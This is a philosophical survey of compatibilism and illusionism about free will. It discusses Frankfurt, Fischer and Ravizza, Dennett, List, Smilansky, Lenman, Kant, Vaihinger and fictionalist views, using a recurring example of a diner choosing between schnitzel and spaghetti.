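Helen Steward and Maria Alvarez object that something counts as an action only if the agent had the power not to perform it. If the device had fired, what followed would not have been the diner's action, so she did have the alternative of not acting. Shabo's *Agency without Avoidability* tries to answer this objection. One reply is that this alternative doesn't matter, because all that could have happened instead was a machine taking her over, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make her more blameworthy.

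If this reply is right, Frankfurt's example shows that lacking alternatives doesn't by itself remove responsibility. Determinism might still remove it, because Black's device never intervenes, whereas in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature rule out alternatives by producing the greed that leads her to take the schnitzel. To answer this worry, a compatibilist has to say which ways of producing an action leave it the agent's own.

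### Desires about desires

Frankfurt himself answered in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. Imagine two addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean instead. The other is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for the wish that a particular desire should move one to act. The unwilling addict's craving overrides his second-order volition, so he is in a way a bystander to what he does. The willing addict takes the drug freely, although he couldn't have refrained either.

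The philosopher Gary Watson asked why a second-order volition should represent the person any better than the craving does. It is only another desire, and she might wish she didn't have it. Adding a third order of desires raises the same question. Frankfurt replied that a person can commit herself to a desire wholeheartedly, leaving no conflict for a higher-order desire to settle. Similarly, someone who checks a sum and is satisfied has a reason to stop, though she could keep checking forever.

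This seems a fair answer to the regress. But it doesn't address the problem with Plum, whom neuroscientists made selfish, because he endorsed his desire to kill White without ambivalence. A fanatic can be just as wholehearted, even if no argument or evidence could change what he does.

### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza therefore judge whether an action is free by the process that led to it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls their account influential and summarizes it as the view that an action is free if the mechanisms behind it respond sufficiently to reasons for and against it. They also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, and Fischer uses this condition to excuse Plum in Case 1.

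Their test applies to the process that actually led to the diner's choice. Black's device meant she could not have left the schnitzel, but it played no part in what she did. So we imagine the device is absent, keep her ordinary way of thinking the same, and ask what she would have done if, for example, her colleague had phoned to say that she hadn't eaten since yesterday. If the diner would have recognized this as a reason to leave the schnitzel and left it, she controlled what she did in the sense that matters, even though she had no alternative.

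Fischer and Ravizza require the process to be responsive enough that the agent recognises a coherent pattern of reasons and would act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. They can't require it to always follow the best reasons, because then nobody would be to blame for knowingly doing wrong. Alfred Mele objected with the example of an agoraphobic man who won't go next door for his daughter's wedding but would run out if his house caught fire. The man recognises reasons well and would act on one of them, so he meets the requirement, yet he doesn't seem free to attend the wedding.

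One could reply that the fire would trigger a different mechanism, but it is hard to find a principled way of telling mechanisms apart. A better reply is to set a stricter standard, requiring that the agent be able to act on a decent range of reasons. This makes the boundary vague, but the boundary between a strong dislike of crowds and a phobia is vague too.

### Dennett on the free will worth wanting

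Daniel Dennett asked what we want free will for. *Elbow Room* (1984), subtitled "The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting", argues that we want to be able to anticipate events, consider what different actions would lead to, and act accordingly. People really do have these abilities, to varying degrees. The abilities are greater in adults than in children, and greater in humans than in other animals.

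Dennett thinks determinism doesn't threaten this sort of freedom, because it doesn't mean that something else is controlling us. To control something is to be able to get it into the state one wants, which normally requires watching how it behaves and correcting it. A pilot controls an aircraft this way. The weather affects the aircraft but doesn't control it, because the weather has no wishes about where it goes. The distant past has no wishes either, so it doesn't control us. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett made a similar point about avoiding harm. If someone sees a brick coming and ducks, she has avoided it, even if she was always going to duck, because she ducked as a result of seeing it.

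Dennett also defended a sense of "could have done otherwise" that is compatible with determinism. J. L. Austin had described missing a very short putt that he felt sure he could have holed. If determinism is true and we replay the shot with every particle in the same place, he misses every time. Christopher Taylor and Dennett argued that we should instead judge his putting roughly as a coach would, by varying the conditions slightly and seeing how often the ball goes in, because the exact replay reveals nothing about his ability. List thinks they were on the right track but finds the permission to vary the details "somewhat ad hoc", and he tries to justify it with his own theory.

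### Does compatibilism change the subject?

Krueger repeats an old complaint that compatibilists show that people act on their wills, which nobody doubted, and then present this as showing that those wills are free. He thinks only libertarian free will is worth debating, and adds that determinism applies equally to causes inside a person and causes outside her.

The last point is correct, but it doesn't help him much. Nothing in physics distinguishes a forged signature from a genuine one either, yet the difference is real. The main charge has more merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers now use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility, though it used to mean a claim about free will. If someone asks whether the diner could have ordered spaghetti, saying that she is responsible because her thinking responds to reasons doesn't answer the question.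 But this criticism doesn't apply to Vihvelin, who defends the ability to do otherwise.

Opponents of compatibilism can also change the subject. List retells a story by the linguist Angelika Kratzer in which a judge wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A Professor Schielrecht tells him that the question makes no sense, because given the *whole* situation, including the murderer's dispositions, nothing else could have happened. Kratzer argues that "can" always means "can, in view of" something, and that context usually tells us what. We can fly to Paris in view of the available transport, but not in view of our bank balance. The judge probably meant "in view of certain aspects of the situation", so the professor answered a different question. Surveys can test whether most people mean what the judge meant.

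The charge is strongest when it comes to basic desert, the idea that someone can deserve to suffer simply for what she did. The abilities Dennett describes give us good reason to argue with people, warn them and hold them to their promises, and sceptics such as Pereboom agree. But people's ability to avoid harm they see coming doesn't settle whether anyone deserves to suffer in this way.

### Alternatives at the level of agents

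List agrees with the critics that many compatibilists weaken the definition of free will. He says free will requires intentional agency, control over one's actions and the real possibility of acting otherwise, not just the possibility of acting otherwise if one had wanted to. He thinks people have all three even if physics is deterministic, and he calls this view "compatibilist libertarianism".

For example, suppose the laws of physics allow only four histories of the world. In the table, each letter with a number stands for a complete physical state, and the words describe the diner's state in psychological terms.

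| | 11:50 | 11:59 | Noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A | a₁: reads the menu | a₂: compares the two dishes | a₃: orders schnitzel |
| History B | b₁: reads the menu | b₂: compares the two dishes | b₃: orders spaghetti |
| History C | c₁: reads the menu | c₂: compares the two dishes | c₃: orders schnitzel |
| History D | d₁: reads the menu | d₂: takes an urgent call | d₃: leaves without ordering |

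The physics is deterministic because each physical state has exactly one successor. But a₂, b₂ and c₂ differ only in details too fine for any psychological description, so they all realise the same agent-level state, "compares the two dishes", and that state has two possible successors.

List writes σ for the function that maps each physical state to the agent-level state it realises. Here σ(a₁) = σ(b₁) and σ(a₂) = σ(b₂), but σ(a₃) ≠ σ(b₃). The two histories match at the agent level until 11:59 and then diverge, so determinism fails at that level. An act is possible for the diner at a given time if she performs it in some agent-level history that matches her actual one up to that time. At 11:59 in History A, she can therefore order either dish. She could still leave without ordering at 11:50, but by 11:59 she no longer can.

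This also gives the right result for Luke. If every physical state that realises his psychology leads him to stay at home, then he can't go out.

Whether real people are like the diner in the table is an empirical question. List admits that his view would be wrong if human psychology turned out to be deterministic. He thinks this is unlikely because genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in how people behave.

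The worry that an undetermined choice is just luck returns, because the diner's psychology at 11:59 is the same in Histories A and B. List answers in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that having several options is different from being random. In History A the diner favours the schnitzel, intends to order it, and wouldn't have ordered it without that intention. This seems enough to make the order hers, but it doesn't explain why she ordered schnitzel instead of spaghetti when her psychology at 11:59 allowed both. That explanation has to come from the physics, which List says is the wrong place to look for choices.

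### Is the branching only ignorance?

The most common objection to List is that the diner has two options only as long as we ignore the details. *No Easy Compatibilism* compares her to someone playing a video game. The state of the game on the screen could come from either of two strings of code, one leading to victory and the other to defeat. The player thinks both outcomes are open, but if she found out which string was running, she would rightly conclude that only one ever was. Likewise, the diner is in a₂, not b₂, and a₂ leads to schnitzel. List can say that she can order spaghetti only if he stops holding the actual physical past fixed, a move some traditional compatibilists have always made.

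Peck argues in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that List is still committed to the hypothetical kind of possibility he wanted to avoid. The table shows why, since the diner could have ordered spaghetti in the sense that she would have done so *if* her particles had been arranged as in b₂.

List has three replies:

- Indeterminism at the agent level means that one agent-level state can have several successors. This remains true however much anyone knows about the particles.
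- We should be realists about every level of description that our best sciences can't do without, and psychology is one of them.
- There may be no bottom level. List and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is coherent, and in such a world it would make no sense to ask whether things are deterministic "really".

The first reply is correct. The branching in the table is a fact about how the physical states fall into groups, and someone who knew every particle would find it there too. But a roulette wheel, described simply as spinning, has thirty-seven possible successors, and nobody thinks that this gives it free will. List would say that the wheel isn't an agent. That is reasonable, but then the branching isn't what distinguishes agents from the wheel, and we still need a reason to ignore the exact physical state when we ask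 what an *agent* can do. The third reply doesn't provide one, since it describes a hypothetical world that may be nothing like ours. Much therefore depends on the second reply, and on whether the sciences of human behaviour really require the kind of alternatives that List describes.

### The argument from decision theory

In *Decision theory presupposes free will*, List (2024) argues for the claim in the title. Decision theorists study how agents choose, or ought to choose, among options. Suppose someone picks an apple over a banana and a coconut, picks the apple again when the only other option is the banana, and picks the banana over the coconut when there is no apple. An economist explains these choices by saying that she prefers apples to bananas and bananas to coconuts.

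On the usual reading, each observation records what she takes when certain fruits are possible choices. If only one choice is ever possible, we have to reread it as "when she *falsely believes* that she could take any of the three, only the apple is possible". Economists could then no longer tell what was on her menu by looking at the table. They would have to find out what she believed, though they like choice data because they can observe it. Advice would also become odd, because recommending the apple is pointless if she can only take the apple, and if she can't take it, she can't follow the recommendation.

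List concludes that decision theorists can't do without real alternatives. He adds that when our best explanations require something, we normally believe in it, at least provisionally, which is why physicists believe in gravity and the Higgs boson. He thinks it would be inconsistent to accept those but dismiss alternatives as a useful fiction.

List also denies that successful prediction counts against free will. He doesn't drink alcohol, and anyone who knows him can predict what he will order in a bar. They use his preferences to work out which drink he has most reason to choose, which doesn't imply that he couldn't order another. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse, by contrast, implies that the laws of physics allow nothing else.

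Knowles accepts that behavioural scientists need alternatives but doubts that they need List's. To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy, we start with the flavours the van sells and use his tastes to narrow them down. List's agent-level possibilities instead hold Freddy's tastes fixed from the start, along with every other large-scale fact. If psychologists discovered strict laws of ice-cream buying, Freddy might have only one option in List's sense, but they would have no reason to stop talking about the flavours he can choose from. We also can't always ignore small-scale facts. For example, which of two shiny pieces of metal a thief can bend with his teeth depends on which one is gold.

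List's replies about levels do not seem strong enough to answer these objections. The fruit experiment also has a simpler reading, in which the menu is whatever she would get if she reached for it. An economist can observe that too, and it can be true in a deterministic world. The conditional analysis failed as an account of what Luke can do, but it may be all an economist needs.

Knowles proposes a different reason for leaving some facts out. When we ask what someone could have done, he thinks we should hold fixed her external circumstances but not her desires, values and character. He defends this by looking at excuses. A cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint can say that anyone would have done the same in her situation, and we learn nothing bad about her. A cashier who steals the money out of greed can say only that anyone *exactly like her* would have done the same, which, as Knowles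 observes, sounds more like a confession. So people are excused when they couldn't have acted otherwise given their external circumstances, and determinism doesn't imply that this is true of everyone.

The proposal handles the hypnosis case, because a desire that a hypnotist implants is external to the person. Knowles also treats phobias and compulsions as external, though he admits he has no better account than Frankfurt's of which desires are truly a person's own. A more serious difficulty is that the state of the world before the thief's birth is also external to him, and under determinism that state and the laws of nature together entail his greed. Knowles replies that if we have good reason not to hold the greed fixed, we have the same reason not to hold fixed everything that entails it. An incompatibilist who rejects this has to explain why "I did it out of greed, and the distant past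 made me greedy" is a better excuse than "I did it out of greed". Pereboom tries to do this with his stories about Plum.

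## The case for keeping a false belief in free will

Saul Smilansky thinks compatibilists and free will sceptics are both partly right. He assumes that nobody has libertarian free will, either because determinism is true or because the idea makes no sense, and asks whether people still have the kind of control that could make them deserve praise, blame or punishment. He thinks they have it in one sense but not in another, and that most people are better off not finding this out.

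### What each side gets right

A thief who steals a coat might have left it if he had noticed a camera, while a kleptomaniac might have taken it anyway. Even if both thefts were inevitable, it would be wrong to treat the two people alike. Smilansky (2025), in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, describes a woman whose compulsion makes her wash her hands dozens of times an hour. If therapy cures her, she gains a great deal of control over her life, even if the therapy worked deterministically.

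Compatibilist control can also be enough for blame. Smilansky imagines a junior manager who regularly parks in spaces reserved for disabled drivers because they are near the entrance. When a disabled colleague complains, he says he can't help it because determinism made him that sort of person. She asks what is stopping him from moving the car, and he has no good reply. Smilansky thinks a heavy fine would be fair after repeated warnings, and arguably fair even if it did no further good, so that he doesn't benefit from his behaviour.

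Suppose a sane adult commits a serious crime after careful thought, with no excuse, and spends the best years of his life in prison. For a compatibilist, he is a clear example of someone who deserves punishment. But hard determinists, who hold that determinism is true and rules out free will, are right that he didn't choose to be a person who would do such a thing. In Smilansky's phrase, his life is "an unfolding of the given". Smilansky calls his situation a trap set by the rest of us, because we keep up a system of punishment knowing that it will ruin some people's lives for being what they are, although we can't tell in advance whose. Critics of utilitarianism object to sacrificing a few people for the general good, and Smilansky thinks the trap is uncomfortably similar, even though it works through the criminal's own choices.

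So the prisoner's punishment is just by one standard of control and unjust by another, and the two verdicts don't contradict each other. How much each standard matters depends on the case. Nobody needs more than compatibilist control when choosing lunch, and it still seems to be enough in the parking case. But a long prison sentence makes the deeper luck hard to ignore, and Smilansky thinks this luck should make us less harsh. He gives no rule for how much less, and accepts that we will often be unsure.

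Smilansky already defended this dualism in his Oxford dissertation, *Free Will, Justice and Illusion* (1990). He used to call it "Fundamental Dualism", but has renamed it "compatibility dualism" so that nobody confuses it with dualism about mind and body. He has also changed how he divides the problem. In 2024 he listed five questions, and in 2025 he reduced them to three:

1. Is there libertarian free will?
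2. If not, do we still have enough control for moral responsibility and desert?
3. If we have lost something, what should we do?

The third question covers whether the loss is good or bad, whether people's beliefs and practices can change, and whether we may tolerate a widespread false belief. The dualism is an answer to the second question and illusionism is an answer to the third, so one can accept either without the other.

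Smilansky complains that readers take him for a hard determinist who adds some compatibilism for convenience. Information Philosopher, for example, lists him among those who deny both free will and moral responsibility. He blames this reading partly on an assumption that one must be wholly a compatibilist or wholly an incompatibilist, and partly on perfectionism, which he thinks explains why sceptics set such a high bar for responsibility. He also thinks that Pereboom's notion of basic desert encourages all-or-nothing answers. In his view, someone who has done everything she could for others deserves praise for her efforts, whether or not praising her does any good, but she deserves it less than she would if she had libertarian free will. A sceptic will ask why her luck in being generous doesn't cancel her desert altogether. Smilansky replies that her control matters too, which is plausible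 in the parking case but harder to accept when a person's whole life is at stake.

### What the illusion protects

Smilansky is wary of teaching people the dualism because he doubts that they would stop there. Philosophy teachers, he observes, often see students give up libertarian free will, skip compatibilism, and conclude that nobody is responsible for anything. He thinks a whole society might do the same, with several bad results.

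**Protection of the innocent.** If nobody deserves punishment, then in one sense everyone is innocent, and a judge may care less about convicting only the guilty. Smilansky worries that officials would gradually lower the standards for prosecution and conviction because they no longer saw punishing an innocent person as a special kind of wrong. He considers this a greater danger than officials framing scapegoats.

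**Achievement and gratitude.** An athlete who has trained for years wants to deserve credit for his medal. On the hard determinist view, his effort was as much a matter of luck as his height. Someone who has spent her life helping others may want them to see that she *chose* to help and deserves their thanks.

**Remorse and self-respect.** We often want wrongdoers to blame themselves. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?*, an essay critical of Smilansky's view, quotes his prediction that they are unlikely to do so if they really believe they could not have acted differently. That belief may also give them an excuse while they are still deciding whether to do wrong. Smilansky doubts that children would grow up dependable if adults never taught them to hold themselves responsible.

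In *On the Alleged Shallowness of Compatibilism*, a study of Smilansky's book *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), Lenman (2002) separates two worries. The first, which Smilansky calls the Dissonance Problem, is that people who also accepted the hard determinist half of the truth might in practice stop respecting compatibilist distinctions, even though those distinctions are justified. The second, the Insufficiency Problem, is that without libertarian free will the justice and self-respect available to us are shallower than we had thought, and this would remain true even if everyone went on behaving well. A false belief in libertarian free will would help with both problems by keeping people motivated and sparing them from seeing what they lack.

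Smilansky thinks that most people already have this belief, so he doesn't propose to spread it. In a passage that Skeptic Ink reproduces, he writes, "I am not saying that we need to induce illusory beliefs concerning free will". He advises leaving the belief alone for as long as the public can sustain it, though he calls our dependence on illusion demeaning and tragic.

### Prisons that would have to be pleasant

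Smilansky also argues that sceptics can't run a workable prison system. If nobody deserves punishment, every prisoner is an innocent person whom the state harms to protect others. The state would owe prisoners generous compensation, so it would have to make their detention very comfortable, which Smilansky calls "funishment". Funishment would deter hardly anyone, so more people would commit crimes and the state would have to detain more of them. Sceptics count all detention as undeserved harm, so by their own standard things would get worse.

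Neil Levy, Bruce Waller and Pereboom have all criticised the argument. A sceptic can reply with Pereboom's comparison with quarantine. We owe people in quarantine decent treatment, but not so much that they would be as happy confined as at home. Smilansky's argument works only if we owe detainees close to full compensation, because anything less gives people a reason to avoid detention. Most people would hate to lose their freedom and live apart from their families, even if the food was good. The sceptic can add that victims of crime don't deserve to suffer either, which limits what the state can owe to those who threaten them.

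Pereboom can give this reply even though he objects to harming some people in order to deter others. If we may detain dangerous people to protect ourselves, and detention is unwelcome even in good conditions, it will deter as a side effect, without being made unpleasant for that purpose. So it seems that a sceptic's prisons would still deter some crime, though they might well deter less than existing prisons and would probably cost more.

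In *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, Smilansky (2024) argues more broadly that it would be irresponsible to reform society on the optimistic assumption that we would be better off without belief in free will. He is right that such a reform would be risky, but keeping the present system also does harm, including, by his own account, injustice to prisoners.

### Is compatibilist justice shallow?

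Lenman, a compatibilist, asks how Smilansky can call compatibilist justice shallow by comparison with something that makes no sense. Let J stand for "there is ultimate justice", the kind that requires libertarian free will, which F says that we have. If J strictly requires F, and F is impossible, then J is impossible too:

□(J ⊃ F) and □¬F, therefore □¬J.

Smilansky holds that something can be worth wanting even if one of the conditions for having it is incoherent. Lenman considers a mathematician who learns that the project he spent his career on had an incoherent aim, and who can sensibly wish he hadn't wasted his career. But this doesn't help Smilansky, because an unwasted career isn't impossible in itself. The mathematician could have worked on something else, whereas nothing else could have given us ultimate justice. Lenman concludes that ultimate justice is nonsense, and that "incoherent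 nonsense is never deep".

The logic is correct, but it may prove less than Lenman thinks. If ultimate desert is impossible, then it is true, not meaningless, that the prisoner doesn't deserve his suffering in that sense. He can still complain that he is losing decades of his life without having done anything that could make this ultimately fair. Lenman needs to show that the punishment can be fully just anyway.

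Lenman describes justice as the best principles for living together that reasonable people could freely accept. Such people would want criminal law to protect them and to punish only those who chose to break it. On this account the prisoner's fate may be tragic, like that of someone who has to be quarantined, but it is not unjust. This is a coherent alternative to Smilansky's view, though someone who thinks punishment fundamentally requires desert will feel that Lenman has left out the point in dispute.

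Smilansky argues that we excuse the kleptomaniac because he can't control his stealing, and that if control matters that much, we should also ask whether an ordinary thief controls being the sort of person who steals. Once we ask this, he argues, nobody is responsible for anything. Lenman finds this slope "genuinely worrying", but thinks that other compatibilists have made progress in explaining where to stop. One of them, R. Jay Wallace, holds that it is fair to hold people accountable if they have a general power to reflect and control themselves. He thinks ordinary excuses never depended on anything deeper. Smilansky responds that there can be more than one source of unfairness, and that the usual excuses may reveal only one. That is possible, but if Wallace has explained those excuses correctly, they no longer lead to the conclusion that nobody is responsible, and Smilansky has to rely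 on the separate intuition that it is unfair to suffer for a character one didn't choose.

Lenman is more convincing about achievement. An athlete can admit that he was lucky to have his talent and determination, and still rejoice in what he has done. It may even be good for him to stop thinking he is ultimately superior to others. Smilansky objected in correspondence that we take a different kind of pride in effort than in height. Lenman agrees, but explains the difference without libertarian free will, by pointing out that a coach can reasonably expect an athlete to try harder but not to be taller.

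Lenman is also unimpressed by Smilansky's argument about the danger to the innocent. Smilansky describes two worlds that are alike except that in one the courts punish only the guilty and in the other only the innocent. The hard determinist perspective gives no reason to prefer either world. Lenman compares this to having a lot of money in a Swiss bank and none in the Cayman Islands, which still makes one rich. Likewise, if the compatibilist perspective gives us a strong reason to prefer the first world, that reason is no weaker because the hard determinist perspective gives us none. This shows that an informed person should go on protecting the innocent, though whether informed people would do so is a question about psychology.

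### Is the belief common, and does it help?

Illusionism therefore depends on evidence, first of all for the claim that most people believe in libertarian free will. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz call this illusionism's descriptive claim in *Folk intuitions, slippery slopes, and necessary fictions*. If most people mean by "free will" roughly what compatibilists mean, there is no common libertarian illusion to protect, and hearing that libertarian free will doesn't exist would do them little harm. Survey researchers disagree about what most people mean.

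Even if the belief is common, it might not be needed. Lenman points out that philosophers have no special competence to predict what would happen without it. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?*, written by a naturalist, reports that in the author's experience, people soon understand that a wrongdoer isn't excused merely because his action had causes, since we still have reasons to protect ourselves, deter crime and rehabilitate offenders. The author also suspects that moral feelings came first and the belief in free will grew out of them, in which case the feelings could outlast the belief. These are conjectures, as the author partly admits. Smilansky's evidence from students isn't much better, because we may not learn much about a society that has had a generation to adjust from students who have just lost the belief in a philosophy class.

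The belief may also do harm. According to the same essay, believing in free will encourages people to think that criminals deserve harsh treatment and that the poor chose to fail. An illusionist has to weigh this harm against the benefits, which aren't obviously greater.

### Can people keep a belief they know is false?

If Smilansky convinces his readers that libertarian free will doesn't exist, they can't simply decide to go on believing in it. *Choose Your Illusion* follows a philosopher called Phil who considers hard determinism, compatibilism and two kinds of libertarianism, and is dissatisfied with all of them. He can't bear to live as a hard determinist, so the illusionist advises him to deceive himself. But avoiding an unpleasant thought is different from believing its opposite. Someone who dreads the end of the holidays can refuse to talk about it and still know that term starts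 on Monday.

The paper then argues, more ambitiously, that Phil can't deceive himself without making the sort of free choice that illusionists deny. He has to pick either compatibilism or libertarianism to pretend to believe. Both look false to him, so neither attracts him more than the other, and the paper concludes that only his own self-control could explain his picking one. This doesn't follow. Phil's indifference shows that his reasons didn't settle the choice, but something else beyond his control could have. A hungry person facing two identical apples also takes one of them, and the cause may be something she doesn't notice, such as which hand she normally uses.

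Smilansky can accept the simpler objection, since he agrees that people can't live with beliefs they fully recognise as illusory. *Free Will as an Epistemically Innocent False Belief* (Tollon, 2023) quotes his explanation that people hold illusions "without complete awareness of their falseness". Most people have never examined the belief, and even a philosopher may stop thinking about determinism outside work. This makes illusionism psychologically possible, but only for people who don't examine the belief too closely.

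### Who would know the truth?

If the illusion works only for people who don't see through it, some people will know that free will is an illusion and many won't. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* accuses Smilansky of trusting the educated classes with a truth he would keep from everyone else, and warns that his view could motivate systematic deception.

The charge is partly unfair, because leaving a belief alone isn't the same as lying to protect it, and Smilansky has argued openly for decades that libertarian free will doesn't exist. But he can do so without weakening the public's belief only as long as few people read him. Sceptics such as Sapolsky now write about free will for a general audience. If their books persuaded the public, silence would no longer protect the illusion, and a teacher who wanted to preserve it would have to evade the question or lie when a student asked directly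 whether libertarian free will exists.

Smilansky's two main ideas are also in tension. On his dualist view, criminals had no ultimate control over what they became, which is a reason to treat them less harshly. But as an illusionist, he recommends leaving most people unaware of that reason. Voters who believe in libertarian free will may see no need for leniency, and the prisoner, who would benefit most from the argument, may never hear it. Smilansky could say that judges and lawmakers should quietly show mercy, but then he really would be relying on an elite. Lenman, by contrast, thinks that when we look at a criminal we should remember that we might have been like him, and that this thought restrains cruelty. If so, it is "the very last thing" we should suppress.

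### False beliefs that help us learn

Tollon defends the belief differently, by asking whether it could help people acquire *true* beliefs. He borrows the idea of "epistemic innocence" from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who developed it in her work on delusions. A false belief is epistemically innocent if it significantly helps someone gain or keep knowledge, or develop intellectual virtues such as curiosity, and if no other belief available to that person at the time would give the same benefit.

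Bortolotti gives the example of BX, a musician who was paralysed in all four limbs by a car accident. His partner left him soon afterwards, but he became convinced that they were still together. The delusion may have helped him through the worst period and kept him willing to talk to his doctors and learn how to live with his injuries, so he might have learned less without it.

Tollon thinks that belief in free will could work similarly. It gives people a more coherent picture of themselves, which makes them more confident, so they explore and learn more. It also gives them a sense of control. He cites a 1977 study of people paralysed in accidents, in which those who blamed themselves coped better than those who blamed chance or someone else. Finally, it encourages people to explain their actions, which can expose their biases. In another study he describes, academics rated otherwise identical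 applications for a laboratory job higher when the applicant was a man, and explained that the men were more competent. Their explanation was false, but once they had stated it, others could challenge it.

The condition that there be no alternative is much harder to meet. Tollon argues that some people constantly feel free, so they find any other account of their actions too implausible to take seriously. He admits that this is probably the weakest part of his case, since many people don't believe in free will and may get the same benefits. He answers that the condition applies to each person separately, so the belief could be innocent for one person and not for another.

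That answer would excuse some people for holding the belief, but it gives much less support to a policy of protecting it, because many others could learn just as well without it. Tollon also leaves open what free will is, so it is hard to tell which false belief is supposed to help. An academic who believes only that her reasons influence her decisions, and not that her choices are undetermined, can still explain why she preferred one applicant, listen to a colleague's objection and discover that she was biased.

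## The case for treating free will as a working assumption

Smilansky thinks a false belief in libertarian free will helps people only as long as they don't examine it. An older tradition holds that someone can examine free will, conclude that it is false or unproven, and still rely on it whenever they act. Some computer scientists reached a similar view by asking what a machine would have to assume about itself to make decisions. Most of these writers are concerned with the ability to do otherwise, though Kant and Vaihinger also wanted to make sense of blame.

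### Kant, Vaihinger and Pinker

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he held that a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom". A diner working out her share of the bill, for example, can't regard her answer both as a conclusion she has reasons for and as a mere effect of the wine she drank. Kant thought that a rational being must regard its judgements, and its decisions about what to do, as the work of its own reason. He concluded that such a being is free for practical purposes, so any moral law that would bind a free being binds it too, whether or not anyone can prove that it is free.

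Kant didn't consider free will a fiction. He thought that every event we can observe, including every human action, has a cause. But he also thought that nobody can know how things are apart from our experience of them, so nobody can disprove freedom. His argument shows at most what a person has to assume while she reasons, and an unavoidable assumption can still be false. It is also unclear how much she has to assume. She must assume that her conclusion depends on her reasons, but a compatibilist can agree and add that those reasons have causes.

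Vaihinger went further in *The Philosophy of "As If"*. He distinguished fictions from hypotheses, which scientists propose in the hope that they are true and drop if they aren't. We know from the start that a fiction is false, and keep it as long as it is useful. Freedom was one of his main examples. He thought it contradicts what we observe, since everything we observe follows laws, and also contradicts itself, because an act that came from nothing would have no more moral worth than an inevitable one. Yet we use the idea whenever we judge what people do, and he thought criminal law rests on it. *Free Will is a Necessary Fiction (They Claim)*, a critical survey of such views, quotes the science writer Matt Ridley making a similar claim about the law.

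The same survey quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who compared free will with the objects of geometry in *How the Mind Works* (1997). There are no perfect circles or infinite straight lines, but the world is close enough to them for the theorems to be useful. Pinker wrote that ethics similarly needs idealised agents who are rational and whose behaviour is uncaused. He thought ethical conclusions apply well enough unless there is outright coercion or severely impaired reasoning.

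Idealisation, fiction and pretence are different ideas. An idealisation is nearly true, as when a carpenter treats a table top as a perfect rectangle. A fiction in Vaihinger's sense can be entirely false. For example, a court may treat a company as a person, though nobody thinks companies are almost human. Pretence concerns what a speaker asserts, so someone can pretend something that happens to be true.

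Pinker's comparison works only if people come close to having free will. The carpenter can measure how far the table's edge departs from a straight line. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws settle both the diner's choice and the kleptomaniac's, and neither choice is closer to being uncaused. Pinker checks for coercion and faulty reasoning, which tells us how close someone comes to being an uncoerced rational agent. That is a reasonable idealisation, but a compatibilist would call it free will and see no need to add that the agent's behaviour is uncaused. According to the survey, in his later book *The Blank Slate* Pinker no longer calls free will a necessary fiction.

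### Can one pretend to be free?

Fictionalists such as Irwin rely on pretence instead. *Mental Fictionalism* (Wallace 2007) explains how this works for other subjects. Someone who doubts that numbers exist can read "2 + 2 = 4" as "in the mathematical fiction, 2 + 2 = 4", which doesn't imply that there are any numbers. Similarly, "the diner could have ordered spaghetti" would become "in the free will fiction, the diner could have ordered spaghetti". Wallace distinguishes fictionalists who think people already speak this way from those who think people should start. People who blame a thief don't seem to be telling a story, so a fictionalist about free will probably has to take the second view.

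Treating free will as a fiction raises the question of which story to tell. Readers can settle disputes about Sherlock Holmes by opening the book, as Wallace notes, but no book settles whether choices in the free will story are undetermined. Moral fictionalists have a related problem. Richard Joyce proposed that people who have given up on moral facts should pretend to believe in them, and Gerritsen, in *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism*, argues that moving from belief to make-believe would disrupt our moral practices. Schwarz, in *Moral fictionalism, cooperation, and motivation*, explains part of the worry, which is that the most useful fiction may not resemble what we believed before. People could likewise be tempted to choose a free will story that flatters them, as the diner would if she said that she freely earned her promotion but couldn't help taking the last schnitzel.

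Suppose she resists this and tries to feel guilty about the schnitzel. Toon's *Fictionalism and the folk* bases a fictionalist view of mental states on Kendall Walton's work on make-believe, and one of Walton's examples suggests what her guilt might be like. Charles watches a film in which green slime oozes towards the camera. His heart pounds, but he doesn't run for the exit. If pretended guilt works like this, the diner may squirm in her chair, but she probably won't skip lunch tomorrow to make up for what she did.

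However, only part of her guilt depends on the pretence. Her colleague really did go hungry, and she really did take the food out of greed. She can be sincerely sorry for that, apologise and buy her colleague a meal without any pretence. She needs the fiction only to believe that she could have left the schnitzel alone even if the entire past had been the same, and so deserves to suffer. That belief would be weaker if it were make-believe, but Pereboom thinks we are better off without it anyway.

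Some sceptics who act as if they have free will don't seem to be pretending. In The Believer's *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, Strawson says he is certain that free will is impossible but "can't really live with this fact from day to day". He sounds like someone who has measured two lines and found them equal, but still sees one as longer.

A serious choice is an easier test for the fictionalist than guilt. An actor playing a man who must decide whether to give his brother a kidney decides nothing, because the script contains the answer and no operation will follow. A fictionalist who faces that choice in real life weighs the consequences for her brother and herself, and the surgeon will act on her answer. She doesn't have to pretend any of this. At most, she pretends that the past and the laws of nature leave both answers open. Philosophers dispute whether deliberation requires believing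 that they do. If it doesn't, it is hard to see what the pretence adds.

If fictionalism adds so little, it risks becoming compatibilism. Shaun Nichols comes close to taking that step openly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bound essays on free will and responsibility*, he argues we should give up our commitment to incompatibilism but keep the attitudes and practices of responsibility, most of which don't depend on that commitment.

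What to call the result may depend on how the term "free will" refers. *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will* (McCormick, 2022) examines this question. People once thought that atoms were indivisible. When physicists split them, they concluded that atoms have parts, not that atoms don't exist. If "free will" works like "atom", it may name the ability people actually use when they choose, even if some of their beliefs about it are mistaken. If it works like "witch" and applies only to something that fits the traditional description, there may be no free will.

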